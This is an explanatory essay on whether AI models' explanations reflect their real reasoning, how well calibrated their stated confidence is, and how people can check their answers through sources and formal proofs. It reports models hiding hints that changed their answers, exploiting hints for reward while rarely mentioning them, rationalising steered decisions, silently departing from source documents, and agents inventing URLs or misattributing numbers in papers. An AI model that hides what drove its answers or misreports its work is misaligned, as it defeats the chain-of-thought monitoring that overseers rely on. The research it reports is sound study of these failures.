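Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often picked B when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for whatever answer the models picked.

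In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Young reports that in the same study, when reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for a higher reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young's test covered 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, and produced 10,276 cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure, but this doesn't show that models have improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company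 serving the model may have updated it.

Comparisons within the study are better evidence of progress. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% against 56.3% for the older QwQ-32B. A second automatic classifier gave a much higher overall rate of 82.6%, but it also ranked the newer model higher in both pairs. These are only two pairs, though, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

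Models also acknowledged some kinds of cue more often than others. They acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5%. An employee who writes "I assume we're turning this one down?" applies the kind of social pressure that models are less likely to acknowledge.

Users may not see a model's acknowledgement of the cue, because it may appear only in the reasoning text, which providers of commercial models often withhold. A keyword count found references to the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keywords are a crude measure, but the gap is large.

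Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested a situation closer to how people use AI agents, which get much of their information from tools. They gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, then asked for help with a contested matter, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a plain summary ("explicit") or raw material such as emails and browsing history ("implicit").

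These researchers wanted more than a mention of the evidence. They counted a chain of thought as disclosing its influence only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer to the user. Their main measure is the share of answers that follow the preference without disclosing this:

undisclosed share = (share that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those that disclose it)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those disclose it, the undisclosed share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers. All 15 models disclosed the preference less often when the same words came from a tool, or when they had to infer it from raw material. The undisclosed share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results, depending on the model. Telling the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models but widened it in four. In four of the seven, the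 gap narrowed mostly because the models became worse at disclosing what they took from the user's message.

If the bank's model behaves the same way, its explanation is less likely to include the fact that it followed a manager's hostile note when it finds the note in the applicant's file than when the employee pastes it into the prompt. Newer models' explanations may include obvious hints in a question more often than before, but they remain much less reliable in the settings where companies increasingly use these models.

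*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these tests are too strict. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short narrative can contain everything a network computes. With more room to write, models mentioned hints up to 90% of the time in some settings. The objection is fair for minor influences, but in Young's test the cue had changed the answer, so an explanation without it leaves out what the reader most needs to know.

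### Changing the reasoning

A cue test can reveal a cause that the model's explanation left out, but it can't show whether the stated reasons affected the answer. To test that, researchers edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. In one experiment, they cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In another, they used a second model to put a mistake in one sentence and let the first model continue from there.

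In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and answered 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so it was clearly using the arithmetic it had written.

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest of these sets, the model got 96% right with or without a chain of thought, so it had little need for one. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

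Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the text helped in ways a reader couldn't see. Replacing it with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the text did more than give the model extra tokens in which to compute. The model did about as well with a paraphrase, suggesting that the exact wording didn't carry a hidden code.

Editing tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. If the model writes "the applicant has too much debt" and then recommends rejection, debt could be the true reason even if the model would have recommended rejection without that sentence. An answer can also depend both on the written steps and on something they leave out. Barez and colleagues describe chains of thought that give the long side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. The correction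 must have come from a computation that the model didn't write down.

### Comparing the text with the activations

With white-box access, researchers can check what a model has written against what is happening inside it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at various points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They used a probe trained on the activations, made the model answer immediately, and had a separate language model, the monitor, read the text so far and judge whether it had reached an answer.

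On MMLU, whose exam questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor couldn't identify the answer until much later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the text still reads as if the question were open. On GPQA Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions are harder, accuracy rose gradually for all three methods. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between how fast the probe and the monitor gained accuracy was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text tracked its activations less closely than DeepSeek-R1's did, even on hard questions.

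Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU with similar accuracy, which suggests that much of the remaining text did little to improve accuracy. Some of the apparent changes of mind were real, though. Sudden realisations and changes of direction appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large shift.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models' decisions about whether to use a tool. In some cases, a simple probe could predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then altered the activations to push the model towards the opposite decision, which changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. In its chain of thought, the model often rationalised the new decision rather than resisting it. This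 is stronger evidence than the probe's predictions alone, because the researchers caused the change themselves and the text gave other reasons for it.

Probes can also mislead, because just before a model names a candidate answer, its activations have to contain that name, whether or not the model ends up choosing that answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several possible answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while another identified the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

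The pattern reversed when they used a different model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU with a probe that read all the reasoning so far. The final answer was then much easier to read than the next candidate. The main result of Boppana and colleagues probably holds, because their set-up is closer to this one and their forced answers also agree with their probes. But being able to read an answer from the activations doesn't by itself show that the model has settled on it.

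### When a task requires written reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from questions that a model could answer without a written chain of thought. Using a hint such as "the answer is C" requires no working out, so there is little reason for the hint to appear there. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examined hints that a model could not use without its chain of thought.

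METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so the models were unlikely to guess them, and a correct answer meant that a model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer outright. Others took several steps to use, such as an email with instructions to solve a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta and add four.

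Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps. This result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which the reasoning must either mention the clue or show every major step in working it out. A model passes even if it says the numbers came to it in a dream, as long as it then does the calculation the clue calls for. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even when the clues were complex.

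The relaxed definition is enough for some purposes. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the first model had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. A safety team could use such a detector as a first filter, but if only one run in 100 involved a clue, about four out of five alarms would be false.

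METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual. Which tasks require written reasoning also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that the final answer was readable earlier in DeepSeek's largest model than in its smaller ones, so a stronger model may do silently what a weaker one has to write down. For the bank, this means that a chain of thought comparing twelve documents is probably informative about how the model compared them. The same model's explanation for an apology deserves much less trust, because the apology took no working out.

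### Training models to explain themselves better

Developers might also train models to give more faithful explanations. This is hard because there is no fixed list of correct explanations to train on. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what influenced that particular model, which can change during training.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) deals with this by measuring which factors influence the model's decisions as it trains. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mention those factors and omit the others. The correlation between a factor's influence and its place in the explanation reached 0.664. Models trained on examples instead could identify the influential factors but struggled to include them in their explanations.

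Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe "features". These are directions in a model's activations that often correspond to a concept, such as city names. They took the correct descriptions from an existing interpretability tool. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on features of the original, compared with 70 for a different model of the same size and 40 for a version of Llama without this training. Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, scored 77. The advantage may therefore come from similarity between the two models rather than from anything like introspection.

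Such training can only make explanations agree with the measure the researchers chose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others.

### Three ways to measure confidence

Even if the employee can't find out why the model gave an answer, she may want to know how likely it is to be correct. Suppose she asks when an applicant last missed a payment, and the model replies "March". She could measure the model's confidence from its token probabilities, from the confidence it states, or from how often it gives the same answer over several runs.

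Token probabilities come directly from the model's calculations, but they depend on wording. If half the probability goes to "March" and the other half to "In March", neither looks certain, although both give the same month. The probability of a whole text also shrinks as the text gets longer. A 300-token letter in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, whether or not the letter is accurate.

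Stated confidence is easier to get, because the employee only has to ask for a percentage. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence can be more useful than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions, but that it changes a lot with the wording of the request, and no way of asking is best in all cases. Small models do particularly badly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A measure calculated from their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

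A model's stated confidence may be as unfaithful as its stated reasons. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal in the model's activations of whether an answer was correct. But the direction of this signal was almost perpendicular to the direction for stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal signal made the stated confidence considerably more accurate. This requires white-box access, so the bank couldn't do it with most commercial models.

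To measure consistency, the employee can ask the same question ten times. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy for this in 2023. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "March" and "In March" count as the same, and then calculates

H = −Σ p(m) ln p(m),

where the sum runs over the different meanings m and p(m) is the probability of each, which she can estimate from its share of the answers. If seven answers mean March, two mean May and one says that the applicant never missed a payment, then

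H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

A nat is like a bit, but uses natural logarithms. The result would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if each meant something different.

The method works with black-box access, but it needs ten runs instead of one and a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. It measures only disagreement between answers, so if the file contains a typing error and the model copies it every time, the semantic entropy is 0 even though the answer is wrong. For long outputs such as letters, someone has to split the text into separate claims and measure each one on its own, since ten letters will rarely all mean the same thing.

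### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes this as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the stated confidence and Z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To estimate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence, cⱼ, and its correctness, zⱼ. For N answers, it is (1/N) Σ (cⱼ − zⱼ)². Lower is better for both measures.

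Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right:

| What the model states | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right) and 50% for the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 |
| 95% for every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The first two rows are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps the employee decide which answers to check. Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones "discrimination". The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination, while ECE measures only calibration.

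*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are still overconfident on average, as people are. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so their stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions, where an employee is most likely to need a warning. Reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates.

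More accurate models aren't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence and compared their Brier scores. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a baseline for calibrated random guessing. A fairly accurate model can score below that baseline because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With four options, a model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence scores 0.19. A model that is right three-quarters of the time but always states 100% scores 0.25, which is worse.

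All these measures need answers that are either right or wrong. If the model is "80% confident" in its rejection letter, it isn't clear what has an 80% chance of being correct. A percentage for each factual claim would be more useful.

### Helpful, honest and harmless explanations

Developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Schneider wants explanations to meet the same standards. He considers an explanation harmless if it contains nothing offensive and no information about dangerous activities.

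Honesty can conflict with harmlessness. If a model writes more curtly to applicants with foreign names, an honest explanation of a curt letter has to give the applicant's name as a reason. The applicant may well find this offensive, but would need to know it to complain.

Safety training can also interfere with a task without the user knowing. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source document when it conflicts with their training. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's chains of thought on such documents, the model reasoned that the source was misinformation and then gave an output that departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source with no mention of this in its reasoning. Correcting misinformation may be right, but a user who asked for a faithful summary needs to know that they haven't received one.

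The conflict between helpfulness and honesty is more common. A child who asks Claude how to add 36 and 59 will learn more from "carry the 1" than from an account of two parallel paths in a neural network, even though Claude used the parallel paths to get the answer. For stated confidence, this conflict may begin in training. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* notes that training on human feedback, which is meant to make models more helpful, pushes their stated confidence further towards certainty.

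A model can sometimes avoid the conflict by saying clearly what it is offering. Claude could present carrying the 1 as a good way to add the numbers, without claiming to have used it. The bank employee's case is harder because she asked for the actual reason the letter leaves out the right to appeal. The most honest reply may be that the model can suggest likely causes but can't tell which one was responsible. That would be less satisfying than the confident answer about three sentences, but it would give her a reason to remove the length limit and see whether the appeal notice comes back.

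## Explanations that let people check the answer

A bank employee about to send a rejection letter written by a model needs to know whether the debt figure is right and whether the stated reason matches the decision on file. She may not need to know why the model wrote the letter as it did. An explanation can help her check the letter even if it contains nothing about the model's computation. If the model adds "total debt £14,200, from page two of the file", she can check the figure against that page.

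*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) considers a common arrangement in which an AI system recommends an answer to a particular case, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. The paper argues that the explanation improves the decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the recommendation is correct. The goal is complementary performance, where the person and the AI system together do better than either would alone.

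Fok and Weld accept that an account of a model's reasoning may have uses their thesis doesn't cover, such as helping a developer find bugs or an auditor check that a company follows the law. For a single decision, though, they consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. Claude's "carry the 1" explanation was an unfaithful account of how it added 36 and 59, but a child who follows the steps can still confirm that the answer is correct.

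### Mazes and certificates

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI system answers "yes" when asked whether a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze, trust the answer or ignore it. If the system also highlights a path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. They then need to solve only the mazes where the highlighted path fails. Together, the person and the system can do better than either alone, even if the system is less accurate on average than the person.

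This resembles NP, a class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether someone can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. A network of 100 points has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible colourings, and no known algorithm finds a valid one in polynomial time for every network. But a program can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. The comparison with mazes is about human effort, since a computer can solve a maze quickly.

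Such checks can often confirm a "yes" but not a "no". If the highlighted path runs through a wall, that path fails, but another may exist. Showing that a maze on paper has no path takes different evidence, such as an unbroken line of wall between the entrance and the exit. For three-colouring, nobody knows a general way to give a short, checkable proof that a network can't be coloured with three colours. Likewise, a page in the applicant's file can confirm to the bank employee that the applicant missed a payment, but a page with no such record can't confirm that they never did.

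Whether an explanation lets someone check the answer also depends on the question. If the maze has three exits and the person wants the nearest one, a path to the recommended exit is little help, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would produce complementary performance. They didn't test this, and the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

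Highlighted text lets readers check some answers but not others. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer without reading further. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader can't tell whether the review goes on to call the film terrible, as it does in Fok and Weld's example.

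### The evidence from earlier studies

To support their thesis, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Number of results | Was there complementary performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes, in all five |
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but perhaps not because of the explanation |

The five successes involved mazes, trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the 21 failures involved explanations based on feature importance, for tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend or spotting fake reviews. In the three ambiguous cases, people also achieved complementary performance when they saw only the system's answers and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

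Fok and Weld give two reasons why feature importance rarely helps. A model can be wrong for a believable reason, as with the film review, and then the explanation makes the error look correct. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then the person may reject a correct answer. Even if they don't, they still have to work out the answer themselves. Feature importance does help with glaring mistakes, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung.

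The pattern in the table comes from a reading of existing studies, not from an experiment. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and their classification matches the outcomes perfectly. Two of the studies used multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld classified the written arguments in one as unverifiable and the interactive arguments in the other as verifiable. Interaction may well have made the answers easier to check, but other differences between the two studies could also have affected the result.

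The tasks differ too. Mazes and trivia questions have definite answers, while nobody can be sure whether a defendant will reoffend. So we can't use the table to separate the effect of a checkable explanation from the effect of a checkable task. A better test would keep the questions the same and change only what people see alongside the answer.

### How much a perfect check is worth

Fok and Weld also use a made-up example to show how much verification could achieve. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time, Blake 50% and the AI system only 10%. The system's explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right, so they accept its correct answers and label the other images themselves:

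- Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82
- Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

A system that is wrong nine times out of ten therefore improves both people's results. The calculation assumes that Avery is equally accurate on the images the system gets right and the ones it gets wrong. She gains nothing if the system is right only about images she would have labelled correctly anyway, and reaches 90% if it is right only about images she would have got wrong.

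The result also depends heavily on the check being perfect. Suppose Avery still recognises every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. Her accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − f) × 0.8, which drops below her original 80% once f is more than about 2.8%. Blake is less accurate on his own, so he can accept up to 11% of the wrong answers before doing worse than he would alone. An explanation that makes a few wrong answers more convincing can cancel the benefit, especially for a skilled person.

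### Decisions without a checkable answer

Psychologists who study groups distinguish "intellective" tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from "judgmental" tasks, which don't. On judgmental tasks, a group can at most reach agreement. Fok and Weld draw on 1980s work by Laughlin and colleagues, who found that a group can solve an intellective task if just one member has the answer and can demonstrate it. That member needs the ability, motivation and time to show the others, who must know enough to recognise a correct solution.

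Fok and Weld count loan decisions as judgmental. Two applications may be identical in every recorded detail, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. No explanation could have helped the bank predict which borrower would default. Fok and Weld therefore criticise the usual definition of "appropriate reliance", which is to accept the system's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. By that definition, the same decision on the same information is appropriate for one borrower and inappropriate for the other. Fok and Weld would rather judge people by whether they follow the system when they can expect it to do better than they would themselves.

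The thesis seems too pessimistic in implying that better explanation methods won't produce complementary performance on judgmental tasks, because many judgments rest partly on facts that someone can check. The employee can check whether the file records three missed payments, even though she can't verify that an applicant will default. If the model misread the file, an explanation that helps her find the mistake can improve her decision without proving it correct. Fok and Weld do allow for degrees of verifiability, and generated text usually falls somewhere in the middle.

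### An experiment with explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment closer to the test missing from Fok and Weld's table. They asked 308 adults in the United States to answer eight two-choice questions each, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta was right on half the questions, but participants didn't know this. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

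The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct. Each explanation was a short paragraph of details supporting the answer and did not describe the model's computation. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is the average of their accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
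|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

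Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as Fok and Weld's thesis would predict. But adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the benefit. The best overall accuracy, 52.6%, was barely higher than Theta's 50%.

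The gain was so small partly because few people looked at the sources. Participants opened at least one in 318 of the 1,232 cases where sources were available, or about 26%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question and gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. They still got most of these questions wrong, although the sources were generally accurate. People chose for themselves whether to open a source, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

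Sources also influenced people who didn't read them. Some participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers without any. Judging an answer by whether it has sources is risky, because a model can list sources for a wrong answer too.

Some explanations let readers catch a mistake from the text alone. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. The contradictions helped, but participants still agreed with 69.7% of these wrong answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. With only three such questions, some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

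These were paid volunteers answering trivia questions, with nothing at stake if they were wrong. An explanation that lets people check an answer only helps if they do check it. An employee who has to sign a letter might check more carefully than the volunteers did, but she might also have 50 letters to get through.

### How researchers score citations

Opening a source is useful only if the source supports the statement that cites it. Researchers measure this with citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they appear with.

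Suppose the employee asks a model what the law requires in a rejection letter, and it replies with five sentences and six citations. If the citations fully support three of the sentences, recall is 3/5, or 60%. If four of the citations support their sentences, precision is 4/6, or about 67%. She needs both numbers, because if only one of the five sentences had a citation, and that citation fully supported it, precision would be 100% but recall only 20%.

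Programs can do some of this scoring. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine for medical questions that retrieves ten abstracts from a collection of about 25.5 million and writes an answer with a citation after each claim. The system then splits the answer into separate claims, and a second model judges whether the cited abstract supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers point out that this tests whether a claim follows from the retrieved text, not whether it is true. A false claim can therefore pass if the cited study was flawed.

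To check a fact, the employee needs only a source that supports it, even if that source played no part in producing the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this corroborative attribution. But a list of sources can mislead readers about how much research went into an answer. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 614 queries on the websites and apps of four Chinese AI services and found that nearly 40% of the listed sources never appeared in the body of the answer.

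The reverse also happened. About 71% of the contact details in the answers didn't match anything in the text the researchers had collected from the cited pages. Some may have come from text the researchers couldn't see, but a user who opened the sources to check a phone number would often not have found it. Zhen and colleagues work for a marketing-analytics company and were mainly interested in how brands appear in answers.

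A source can support an answer's claim and still mislead. For example, an answer might recommend a product and accurately cite a review whose writer earns a commission on sales. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a separate test for this in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*. It flags an answer if the source has a relevant interest, the answer adopts the source's claim, the interest affects how people should interpret that claim, and the answer doesn't disclose the interest. If any of these is unknown, the case stays unresolved. They tried the test only on artificial records, so how often such omissions occur is still unknown.

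### What audits have found

In the best-known audit of citations, Liu and colleagues examined four generative search engines in 2023. Zhen and colleagues report that in that audit, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they appeared with (precision). Search engines and models have changed a great deal since then, but more recent audits measure different things, so they don't show how much these two numbers have improved.

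According to Zhen and colleagues, Allaham and Diakopoulos found in 2026 that about 16% of the sources cited by four generative search engines were AI-generated. These sources are weaker evidence, though not necessarily wrong, because the model that wrote one may have made the same mistake as the model that cites it. A reader who checked the answer against the source would then find that they agree.

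*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the pages that AI systems cite exist. The researchers checked the web addresses that ten models and agents gave in response to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't work, depending on the system. The researchers counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their addresses, though some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

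Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented about 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for models that run a simpler search. Most of the gap came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which gave about 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 in each report. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%. In this audit, a long list of references was no sign that the individual references were reliable.

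The share of broken links also varied by subject. In a second set of questions, 17.4% of the web addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in healthcare didn't work, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests an address and looks it up in the archive. The share of addresses confirmed dead fell below 1% for all three models, and GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, often because the websites block automated visitors. The model also has to be able to use the program well, and a smaller model kept suggesting addresses that the program had already flagged. Even when an address works, someone has to read the page to check whether it supports the claim.

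Any single audit is also only a sample. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) submitted the same queries to three search services every day for nine days and, separately, every ten minutes. The cited sources changed considerably between runs, although the pages mostly stayed the same. An employee who repeats her question to double-check an answer may therefore get different sources.

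### Real numbers in the wrong place

When AI agents do research, their own files often contain the evidence for their claims. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines 135 papers by nine agents that had each attempted 15 open research problems. An AI judge had already checked the papers for integrity and passed only 21. People often describe such failures as fabrication, so the researchers looked at where the unsupported numbers came from.

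They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. For example, a paper might report an accuracy that the agent had computed for another model. The obvious automatic test, searching the files for the number, accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The bank's letter could fail in the same way. If it gives the applicant's debt as £14,200, but page two of the file lists that number as their income, a quick search will seem to confirm the debt.

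The researchers built a checker that also tests whether the text around a number identifies the right result. It certified about 23% of the claims, and people judged 78 of the 85 certified claims to be traceable to the right source. Most of the claims it couldn't certify were traceable too (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so a failed check doesn't show that a claim is wrong. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the traceable claims, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

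Automatic judges can also be inconsistent. The researchers had a second AI judge, with a different model and set-up, assess 30 of the papers for integrity, and it passed twice as many as the first. Even when a number is traced correctly, that is little evidence that the experiment behind it was any good.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to the ideal of an explanation that lets people check the answer. When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, a computer can check every step. A proof that Lean accepts establishes the theorem, but the theorem may still be true if Lean rejects a particular proof of it.

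Mathematicians used to depend much more on trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally check every result they need, so they rely on people they know and journals they respect. This reliance sometimes fails even for famous results. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that spheres cannot be stacked more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were only "99%" sure it was correct. Hales then began a project to check the proof by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

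Lean divides the work between two programs. A large one, the elaborator, translates what a person or a model has written into a minimal formal language. A small one, the kernel, checks the result step by step against the rules of logic. Mathematicians therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the elaborator or the AI model, to know that a proof is valid. To reduce the risk from bugs in the kernel, programmers have written versions of it in several programming languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

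A valid proof can still be a proof of the wrong thing. In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggested four questions to ask about any proof that someone says Lean has checked. Xataka applies them to the Riemann proof:

- **Is the statement the right one?** The proof uses a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
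- **Does it prove exactly that statement?** A separate program confirmed that it does.
- **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** All the kernels accepted it, and it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Computers can do nearly all the work of answering the last three questions. A mathematician has to answer the first, but here needs to read only one line and the definitions behind it. This lets people be confident in a proof too long for anyone to read.

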